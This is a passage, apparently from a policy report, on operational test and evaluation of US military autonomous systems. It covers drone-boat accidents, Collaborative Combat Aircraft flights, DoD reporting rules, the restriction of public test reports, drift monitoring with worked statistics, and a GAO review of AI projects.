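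DARPA did not reveal who won the dogfights, and its announcement gave no figures for the safety pilots' workload or how well they could predict the software's next move. The project studied trust separately. University of Iowa researchers fitted sensors to pilots in a training jet to see how the pilots responded when automation flew the aircraft and they worked on another task.

In May 2024 Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the X-62A for about an hour. Afterwards, according to the Associated Press, he said he would trust the software to decide whether to launch weapons. His flight included no weapon launches, so he had little evidence about that decision. A tester would call this confidence and want to know how often the software chose the wrong target before calling it calibrated trust.

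The Air Force has since planned a new radar for the X-62A and begun converting ordinary F-16s at Eglin Air Force Base to carry autonomy software. Pilots will stay on board and will be able to start or stop the software. DARPA has a follow-on project on combat between several aircraft at longer range.

### The Navy's small drone boats

The Navy's small drone boats have no crew on board to take over. Reuters reported in August 2025 that a software fault had stalled one boat during a Navy test off California the previous month. While officials tried to fix it, a second boat hit the stalled boat's side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. Saronic had built one of the boats and BlackSea Technologies the other.

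A few weeks earlier, in a separate test, a BlackSea vessel suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water, and rescuers pulled the captain out. Reuters's source blamed software failures and human error for both accidents, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from other companies.

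The Wall Street Journal later reported that more than a dozen drone boats had also shut down during a Navy exercise off California in May 2025. They had rejected their instructions and stopped as a precaution, which left them drifting in the path of other vessels. Stopping is often the safest response for a machine in a warehouse, but a boat that stops in front of another becomes an obstacle, so a safe response at sea has to include warning every boat nearby.

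After the July collision, the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the companies supplying the control software. Reuters described the test as a showcase for the boats, and neither newspaper account presents these events as operational testing. Small uncrewed surface vehicles were on the oversight list as a category on 30 September 2025, but DOT&E's report for that year has no chapter on them.

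The public knows little about the people involved beyond the phrase "human error". The accounts don't establish who made the error, what the display showed or whether anyone sent a stop command. The operator may have had little time to act. At 30 knots, a boat covers about 150 metres in ten seconds, and in that time an operator would have to notice the stalled boat, work out which other boat was heading for it and send the right command. A useful log would record both boats, each company's software and the operators' actions against the same clock, so investigators could see whether the operator had a real chance to prevent the collision.

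### Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The Air Force wants its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), a family of uncrewed jets, to fly alongside crewed fighters. It picked two designs for the first batch, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A. An Experimental Operations Unit under Air Combat Command held exercises in April and July 2026. Anduril says its aircraft flew several times a day in the July exercise, according to Defense Daily's *Anduril Says 2nd CCA Exercise With Air Combat Command's EOU*.

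Defense Daily's *Experimental Operations Unit Flights To Spur CCA Increment 2 Requirements* reports that the unit's flights are also meant to shape requirements for the second batch. This is valuable because pilots can ask for changes before the Air Force finalizes the design. But the unit's members are helping to decide what the system should do, so they aren't typical users.

In October, in the flight most relevant to teaming, an F-22 pilot gave broad tactical instructions to one YFQ-44A, and its software determined how to carry them out, including manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test* lists the Experimental Operations Unit and the 422nd Test and Evaluation Squadron among the participants. The Air Force will use the data for software integration, developmental testing and its plans for using the aircraft, so the flight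 was a demonstration even though operational testers took part.

ExecutiveGov didn't report how many instructions the pilot gave, how many the aircraft misunderstood or how much attention the pilot had left for flying. Those figures will matter more as the number of aircraft grows. If each aircraft needs ten seconds of the pilot's attention every minute, one takes up 17% of the pilot's time and four take up 67%, not counting any surprises. An Air Combat Command official told Defense Daily that the Air Force hopes to use autonomy to reduce the number of people supervising its systems. Testers would need to find out at what workload a supervisor starts to miss things.

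Stassis (2026) reports in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* that on 26 October several CCA flew in formation for the first time and practised tactics against aircraft beyond visual range. They used Shield AI's Hivemind software. UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time* reports that the company did not disclose how many aircraft flew or which models.

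Shield AI expects that the Air Force will eventually fly a mission, update the software overnight and fly again the next day. That would suit development well, but in an operational trial each update could be a reason to repeat the readiness review, and the testers could never build up many flights with one version.

In November a YFQ-42A fired an AIM-120 missile from its internal bay over the Mojave Desert. The target was digital, so the test showed that the aircraft could carry and launch the missile, but not that the missile would hit a real aircraft. Indian Defense News' *Collaborative Combat Aircraft History* (2026) adds that earlier flights with inert weapons checked how the aircraft responded to operators' commands, but it gives no results.

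The Air Force had already awarded production contracts for both aircraft in June, four months early, and expects to buy more than 150 by the end of the decade. It had not yet chosen the software. Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026) reports that three companies were competing initially and that the service planned to name a main supplier by summer 2027. In late September an Air Force official said the choice was getting close, according to Shephard Media's *US Air Force CCA programme to achieve multiple milestones*.

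This limits what testers can learn about the human-machine team from any of the 2026 flights. A pilot who learns to predict one company's software may be surprised by another's, even in the same airframe. The Air Force plans to pay the full licence fee only for software that meets users' needs and reflects their feedback. That gives companies a reason to listen to pilots, but pilots may prefer software that is pleasant to work with over software whose mistakes they can catch. Results from tests with planted errors would be a better basis for payment than pilots' opinions alone.

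Both aircraft were due to join Emerald Flag, a large exercise, in December 2026. *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick, 2026) describes it as a new opportunity to test how they work with crewed aircraft. An exercise can show problems that a single flight can't, such as two pilots giving one aircraft conflicting orders. Emerald Flag will count toward an operational evaluation only if testers have agreed beforehand what data they need. The CCA programme was on the oversight list in September 2025. If it stays there, the operational test office will have to approve the plan for the formal trial.

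### Uncrewed systems in the fiscal 2025 report

The unclassified report for fiscal year 2025 has no chapter on CCA either, but DOT&E covers several other uncrewed systems.

| System | Purpose | State of operational testing |
|---|---|---|
| MQ-25 Stingray | Refuels aircraft from a carrier | DOT&E had approved no operational test plan |
| MQ-4C Triton | Watches large areas of sea | The Navy had not begun initial operational testing, but had fielded five new configurations since 2023 |
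| Mine countermeasures boat | Hunts or sweeps mines for the Littoral Combat Ship | The Navy ran no operational tests of the ship's mine package during the year |
| Air-launched effects | Small drones that find, deceive or attack air defences | The Army cancelled the operational demonstration because the technology was immature |

The Navy wanted to support its MQ-25 production decision with data from a prototype that Boeing owned and flew between 2019 and 2021. DOT&E judged this inadequate. The prototype differed from the later design in its structure, fuel system and communications, and Boeing flew it from its own ground station rather than the Lockheed Martin one that Navy crews will use. Even if the two aircraft had been identical, the flights would have provided little evidence of how those crews will work with the MQ-25.

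Testers dedicated three flights in December 2024 to assessing Triton's signals intelligence, but the Navy still hasn't demonstrated a reliable way to collect that data from the aircraft. DOT&E therefore can't judge how effective Triton is at its main intelligence mission. DOT&E does expect that an earlier configuration would be too unreliable to keep up the planned pace of flights.

The Navy declared the mine countermeasures boat and its sonar ready for initial use in fiscal year 2023 and approved full-rate production. The boat's minesweeping version has been rated unsuitable since 2022. DOT&E can't determine whether the ship's whole mine package is effective, because the Navy fielded two helicopter-borne parts of it in 2016 without initial operational testing and doesn't intend to complete the evaluation.

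None of the entries on these four systems gives figures for operators' workload, trust or mistakes. Some of that information may be in classified reports, such as the one on Triton from May 2025. DOT&E's acting head, Carroll Quade, argues in the introduction to the annual report that measuring workload, fatigue and frustration is more important than ever, and that surveys are often the only way to do it. For these systems, testers could also record when operators intervene and whether they are right to do so.

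The air-launched drones may need such records most. The Army wants them to work in swarms, reassign tasks when one is lost and carry out a commander's intent without direct intervention. In July 2025 it moved them to an urgent-needs route, and DOT&E took the programme off its oversight list. DOT&E also wants ranges where several uncrewed systems can operate together safely, with enough radio spectrum and with instruments to record their effects on a mission. Without these ranges, soldiers on operations may be the first to see how a whole swarm behaves.

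## Reporting the result and testing again after fielding

After the trial of the search aircraft, the test agency has days of recordings, the observers' logs and six pilots' answers, but the official who decides whether to buy more aircraft will see only what the agency puts in its report. The squadron will then fly the aircraft for years, with new software and over new coasts, and someone has to notice when the report no longer describes the aircraft accurately.

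### What the report contains and who receives it

Under DoD Instruction 5000.98, the Department of Defense has the test agency write a plan and a report for every operational test event, though one report may cover several events. Each report must give:

- the test conditions and the way testers collected the data
- the limitations of the test
- the data, including any simulation results
- the evaluation
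- recommendations that help the decision-maker and the users

The agency may add lessons learned and questions for a later test. It has to deliver the report in time for the decision it supports.

If a programme is on the oversight list, the operational test office also writes its own report. For an interim decision, such as moving to another acquisition pathway, the office judges whether the testing was adequate, gives preliminary findings on the four qualities, and describes the risks to the next test phase, the programme and the troops. For a production or fielding decision, it gives final findings. Both kinds of report end with feasible recommendations and go to the Secretary's office, Congress, the milestone decision authority, the Joint Staff and the services.

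The search aircraft is not on the list, so there will be only the agency's report. The department's instruction has the agency send it to the service chief and the programme manager but doesn't mention the milestone decision authority, who makes the purchase decision. In practice, the findings may reach that authority through the programme manager, who wants the aircraft to succeed. The test strategy should therefore have the agency send its report directly to the milestone decision authority.

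### Whether teaming and decision evidence must appear

In paragraph 4.5 of the AI test manual, the Department of Defense tells test agencies to produce their reports in accordance with DoD Instruction 5000.98 and DoD Manual 5000.96. The paragraph is a single sentence and adds nothing specific to AI.

DoD Manual 5000.96, *Operational and Live Fire Test and Evaluation of Software* (2024), covers military software in general. Its reporting paragraph refers the agency back to the instruction. It adds that reports should be short enough to keep pace with software releases, and that agencies can draw on data dashboards and combine several automated tests. Elsewhere, the manual calls for test strategies to include plans to evaluate users' workload and their trust in the system, but the reporting paragraph mentions neither.

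These documents therefore don't require a separate finding on teaming or on how the system decided, and their wording leaves unclear whether the report must mention teaming at all. A tester could argue that it must, because under the AI test manual the evaluation of human-machine integration informs the findings on effectiveness and suitability, and under the instruction the report must include the evaluation and its data. On that reading, an agency that measured teaming and left it out would be omitting part of its own evaluation. But another agency could write "the unit can find boats with the aircraft" and maintain that the teaming results had informed that sentence.

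The argument is weaker for decision evidence. Agencies have to evaluate interpretability, collect data on how well the system senses, processes and acts, and document unexpected outcomes. The department doesn't specify that they must share any of this outside the agency.

Shorter reports make the omission more likely. A dashboard can show a new precision score after every automated run, but it can't show how pilots respond to the aircraft unless pilots have flown with it. A report drawn mostly from dashboards will therefore contain mainly outcome evidence.

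The working group can solve this before the trial. A test strategy has to describe its deliverables, so the group can specify there that the report will have separate findings on outcomes, teaming and decisions. If the agency later drops one of these findings, it will depart from a strategy the decision-maker approved.

### A findings page for the search aircraft

Suppose six crews each flew four searches, one for each combination of clear air or haze, with or without the aircraft. Each search had eight boats to find, so the crews searched for 48 boats under each combination. The results below are invented.

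| Evidence | Measure | Clear air | Haze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Boats found with the aircraft | 45 of 48 | 33 of 48 |
| Outcome | Boats found without it | 38 of 48 | 22 of 48 |
| Outcome | The aircraft's reports that were false | 2 of 47 | 7 of 43 |
| Teaming | Planted false reports that pilots accepted | 2 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Teaming | Correct reports that pilots rejected | 0 of 45 | 3 of 36 |
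| Teaming | Searches of the wrong area that pilots corrected within 60 seconds | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Decision | Missed boats that never entered the camera's view | 2 | 2 |
| Decision | Missed boats that the classifier scored too low to report | 0 | 10 |
| Decision | Missed boats whose reports the radio failed to send | 1 | 0 |
| Decision | False reports that the aircraft marked as high confidence | 0 of 2 | 6 of 7 |

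Crews found 78 of 96 boats with the aircraft and 60 of 96 without it, so a decision-maker who saw only these outcomes would probably buy more aircraft. The teaming results show a problem in haze, where pilots accepted two-thirds of the planted false reports. The decision evidence suggests this happened because the aircraft marked most of its own false reports in haze as high confidence, which gave pilots little warning. Testers could check this by showing pilots the same reports without the confidence label.

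The agency might then recommend buying the aircraft, telling squadrons not to rely on the confidence label in haze, and testing a corrected label with pilots before lifting that restriction. A single finding of "effective" would not justify such a specific recommendation. An overall grade would be even worse, because the good search results would hide the problem in haze.

The page also needs to state the test's limitations next to the numbers. Only six crews took part, and none flew in winter. The 8 of 12 result is enough to show that something is wrong, but not enough to predict how often other pilots will accept a false report.

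### The withdrawal of the annual reports

Most readers outside the government never see an agency's full report. For 25 years they could read the operational test office's unclassified annual reports, which summarised results for major programmes. On 30 July 2026 the Director, Amy Henninger, restricted access to all of them, according to *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026), a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times. Readers now need a Common Access Card, which the department issues only after a background check.

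The department called the change a proactive security measure, arguing that foreign adversaries could use AI to combine scattered unclassified facts into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles" of American forces and infrastructure. The argument has some merit. A reader might learn from one year's report that an aircraft performs poorly in haze, and from another that its radio link fails under jamming. An analyst could always have combined these facts, but software can now do so across thousands of pages very quickly.

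Restricting access does little to protect the old reports, however. Anyone could have copied them over the previous 25 years, and a foreign intelligence service probably did. POGO found that the files were still on the department's website on 17 August, available to anyone who knew their addresses, because the office had removed only the links. The restriction could do more to protect future reports, though the office could also put the most sensitive details in a classified version and publish the rest.

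POGO believes the removal broke the law. One statute requires the office to send Congress an annual report that "is unclassified and does not require safeguarding or dissemination controls". Another requires the department to post on a public website the reports it must send Congress. Greg Williams, POGO's defence policy director, told Bloomberg that he didn't see how the department could get around such plain language without going to Congress.

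Senator Warren accused the department of hiding weapons malfunctions that could kill people. At Henninger's nomination hearing in 2025, Warren had asked her to promise that the reports would inform the public as much as possible, and Henninger had agreed, "to the maximum extent possible". Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that Warren and Representative Norcross wrote to Hegseth in August and asked for answers by the 26th. Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, told Military Times that Congress would have much less information when deciding how to buy weapons.

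The defence committees should still receive the reports directly, so the loss most affects other members of Congress, journalists, researchers and voters. In a milder precedent, officials briefly took the reports off the website after the attacks of September 2001 but still gave printed copies to news organisations.

The public had learned little about machine teammates from these reports, since the latest entries on uncrewed systems contained no figures on operators' trust or mistakes. But the reports showed which systems had entered service without an operational test. Outsiders will find it harder to learn whether the next autonomous aircraft had an operational test before entering service, or to compare its problems in service with what testers predicted.

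### Monitoring after fielding

A test report describes the software version that flew and the conditions the testers tried. Afterward, the software, the weather, the enemy or the way the squadron uses the aircraft may change. *Data drift* is a gradual shift in a model's inputs away from its training data. For example, if the squadron moves north for the winter, the classifier will receive images with low sun and sea ice, which were rare or absent in its training data.

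The Department of Defense requires test agencies to make timely detection of data drift possible, and every test strategy under the AI test manual must include a monitoring plan. The programme manager also needs a plan for sustaining the system, including whether it is feasible to supply new data to update its models. Under the software manual, operators monitor the system and testers support them. The squadron will therefore have to watch for drift in the search aircraft as well as fly its missions.

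Monitoring inputs is easier than monitoring errors because nobody has to know the right answer. The aircraft can record the brightness and contrast of its images, how many show haze, and how often the classifier gives each confidence level. If 15% of images showed haze in the trial and 40% do in service, the trial results may no longer apply, even if nobody has noticed a mistake. But the programme also needs to count errors, because some changes in inputs do no harm and these simple measures can miss others that do, such as an enemy painting its boats a new colour.

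### Working out whether errors have increased

In the invented trial, 9 of the aircraft's 90 reports were false, a rate of 10%. Suppose the squadron later checks 100 reports and finds 18 false ones. If the true rate is still 10% and the reports are independent, the chance of finding 18 or more is:

P(*X* ≥ 18) = Σ C(100, *k*) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = 18 to 100, ≈ 0.010

That is about 1%, so 18 is a reasonable number to trigger an investigation. It is less good at catching small changes:

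| True share of false reports | Chance of 18 or more in 100 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1% |
| 15% | 24% |
| 20% | 73% |
| 25% | 96% |

If false reports doubled to 20%, the squadron would miss the change in about one check out of four. A trigger of 16 would catch the doubling 87% of the time, but would also raise a false alarm in 4% of checks when the rate had not changed. Even with a trigger of 18, monthly checks would have about an 11% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a year.

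The 1% figure is calculated as if the trial's rate were exact, although that rate comes from only 90 reports. If the trial and field rates were the same, a gap at least this large would appear about 8% of the time, given 27 false reports in the two samples combined. The gap is still a good reason to look into the problem, but a weak reason to ground the aircraft.

The testers should look at the weather first. In the trial, 16% of reports were false in haze and 4% in clear air. If all 100 field reports came from hazy days, there would be a more than one-in-three chance of 18 or more false reports even if the classifier had not changed. The squadron would still have a problem with false reports, but retraining might not fix it. The programme should set a separate trigger for each condition.

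The squadron can also count false reports. Crews normally fly only to contacts they have accepted, so they never learn whether the rejected ones were real. Suppose pilots accept every correct report and half of the false ones. If 20 of the aircraft's 200 reports are false, crews will visit 190 contacts and find 10 false ones, or 5%. If 40 are false, they will visit 180 contacts and find 20 false ones, or 11%. A squadron that compared this 11% with the 10% from the trial would conclude that nothing had changed, although the true rate had doubled to 20%. Crews should therefore check a random sample of all reports, including some that the pilot rejected.

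Missed boats are harder still, since they leave no report to check. The squadron could ask a few friendly boats to record their positions during routine training flights, then compare those positions with the aircraft's log. This takes little extra flying and is probably the only way to find out whether recall has fallen.

### Deciding when to test again

DoD Instruction 5000.98 makes the programme manager, together with the test agency, responsible for setting measures and triggers for new evaluation. The Department of Defense gives the passage of time and a substantial change in the environment or mission as examples, and wants triggers that are clear and quantifiable. For the search aircraft, they might be:

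| Trigger | First response |
|---|---|
| Six months since the last evaluation | Score the current model on new independent images |
| 18 or more false reports in 100 checked reports from the same conditions | Review the logs, then repeat the relevant trial flights |
| A season or coast that the trial did not cover | Fly over boats at known positions before relying on the aircraft |
| A retrained model or a new camera | Compare the old and new versions, then fly a short set of searches |
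| A new enemy decoy | Show it to the classifier and to pilots |
| A redesigned display or a shorter training course | Repeat the test with planted errors |

The last trigger is easy to leave out because its two changes don't affect the software that finds the boats. They can still affect how many false reports pilots accept.

Under the instruction, follow-on operational testing applies to most acquisition pathways but not to the rapid or urgent-needs routes. The duty to set triggers still applies on those routes, and under the AI test manual, testing continues while the system is in service. But a programme manager who sees no follow-on test on the rapid route could fail to budget for later testing. The search aircraft's strategy should therefore list its later tests and provide funding for them, even if it doesn't call them follow-on tests. If the aircraft will go straight from the rapid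 route into regular service, the department also requires the operational demonstration to be as thorough as an initial operational test.

Testers will also keep falling behind if the developer releases a model every two weeks and a set of test flights takes three. The department wants agencies to automate tests as far as possible, which works well for scoring a classifier. Teaming tests need pilots, so their findings will go out of date first. The programme could run automated tests on every release and send only some releases to the squadron, each after test flights in which pilots face planted errors.

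### Which earlier results still count

Test agencies must have a way to review data they have already accepted if later changes to hardware or software may have affected it. Under the AI test manual, test plans must also identify how the system's performance is changing and how the changes relate to earlier tests. The department leaves the judgement about each result to the testers. For the search aircraft, they might decide as follows:

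| Earlier result | After retraining the classifier | After redesigning the display | After moving to a new coast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel use and range | Keep | Keep | Keep, with an allowance for weather |
| Precision and recall | Measure again | Keep | Measure again |
| Pilots' acceptance of false reports | Repeat with the new model's errors | Measure again | Check with local examples |
| Response to the stop command | Repeat briefly | Repeat briefly | Keep, if the radio link is as good |

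Regression testing checks that an update hasn't broken something that used to work. The Department of Defense includes it at three stages before software reaches users. For a learned model, testers should compare the old and new versions image by image, because a better total can hide new failures. Suppose the old classifier finds 400 of 500 boats in a set of images and the new one finds 420. The new one might find 50 boats that the old one missed but miss 30 that the old one found. If most of those 30 are small wooden boats, a squadron that searches for fishermen may be worse off.

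Pilots who knew the old version's weak points won't expect the new ones. Under the software manual, agencies also judge whether the programme adequately updates its training and documentation in each development cycle. For the search aircraft, a single page showing pilots some of the 30 new misses would be more useful than a release note about recall rising from 80% to 84%.

### Going back to an earlier version

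If an update causes problems, restoring the previous version is often the quickest fix. The software manual calls for test agencies to confirm that a procedure for doing so exists and works. Developmental testers try it first, and operational testers check it under realistic conditions.

For the search aircraft, a squadron mechanic should restore the old model between two flights, using the standard instructions and without help from the developer. Testers would time the work and confirm that the old model still runs with the current display and radio. They should also test two aircraft running different versions on the same search, since a pilot may not realise that "high confidence" means something different on each.

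The old version isn't always safer, because the developer may have replaced it to fix a dangerous fault, or the squadron may have moved to a coast where the old model performs worse. Its test results also go out of date while it sits in storage. The programme should therefore decide in advance which earlier version it would restore, who may order the change, and whether the aircraft should instead switch to a simpler search pattern until the testers know more.

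### GAO's review of ten projects

GAO, the auditor that examined the cuts to the test office, published a review of the department's AI projects on 14 October 2026. It surveyed 10 officials helping to build 10 weapons and tools that use AI for jobs such as identifying targets and processing surveillance. Three of them didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story published by KJZZ. Four said their projects' requirements did not align with the department's tenets for responsible AI. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the systems in operations.

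The six tenets come from a 2021 memorandum and include real-time monitoring. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that a memorandum is not a department instruction. The AI test manual is stricter because it requires a monitoring plan in the test strategy of every system it covers. A project that used only generative AI would fall outside the manual and have only the memorandum for guidance.

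Ten projects are too few to say much about the more than 300 that the department is building. If GAO had chosen them at random, the 90% confidence interval for three out of ten would run from about 9% to 61% of all projects. Auditors often choose projects for variety, and if GAO did the same, that range doesn't apply. An official who doesn't know about monitoring may also work on a project where a colleague has already planned it. Some of the ten projects were at an early stage, and most of the officials said they had taken at least first steps toward following the tenets.

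The answers are still a useful warning, because monitoring is hard to add late. The search aircraft can report on its own images only if someone has paid for the recorder, secured the rights to the data and given the squadron time to check reports. The best time to arrange all three is before the contract, which is also when an official is most likely to answer "don't know".

The officials told GAO that more access to people who know the guidelines would help them. The department's Responsible AI Division, which helps teach the guidelines, had permission to hire 10 people in 2023 but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026, and GAO thought it unlikely to fill the rest. GAO recommended that the department address the shortage and more clearly define the responsibilities and meeting schedule of the office that oversees this work. The department agreed with both recommendations but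 had carried out neither by 22 October.
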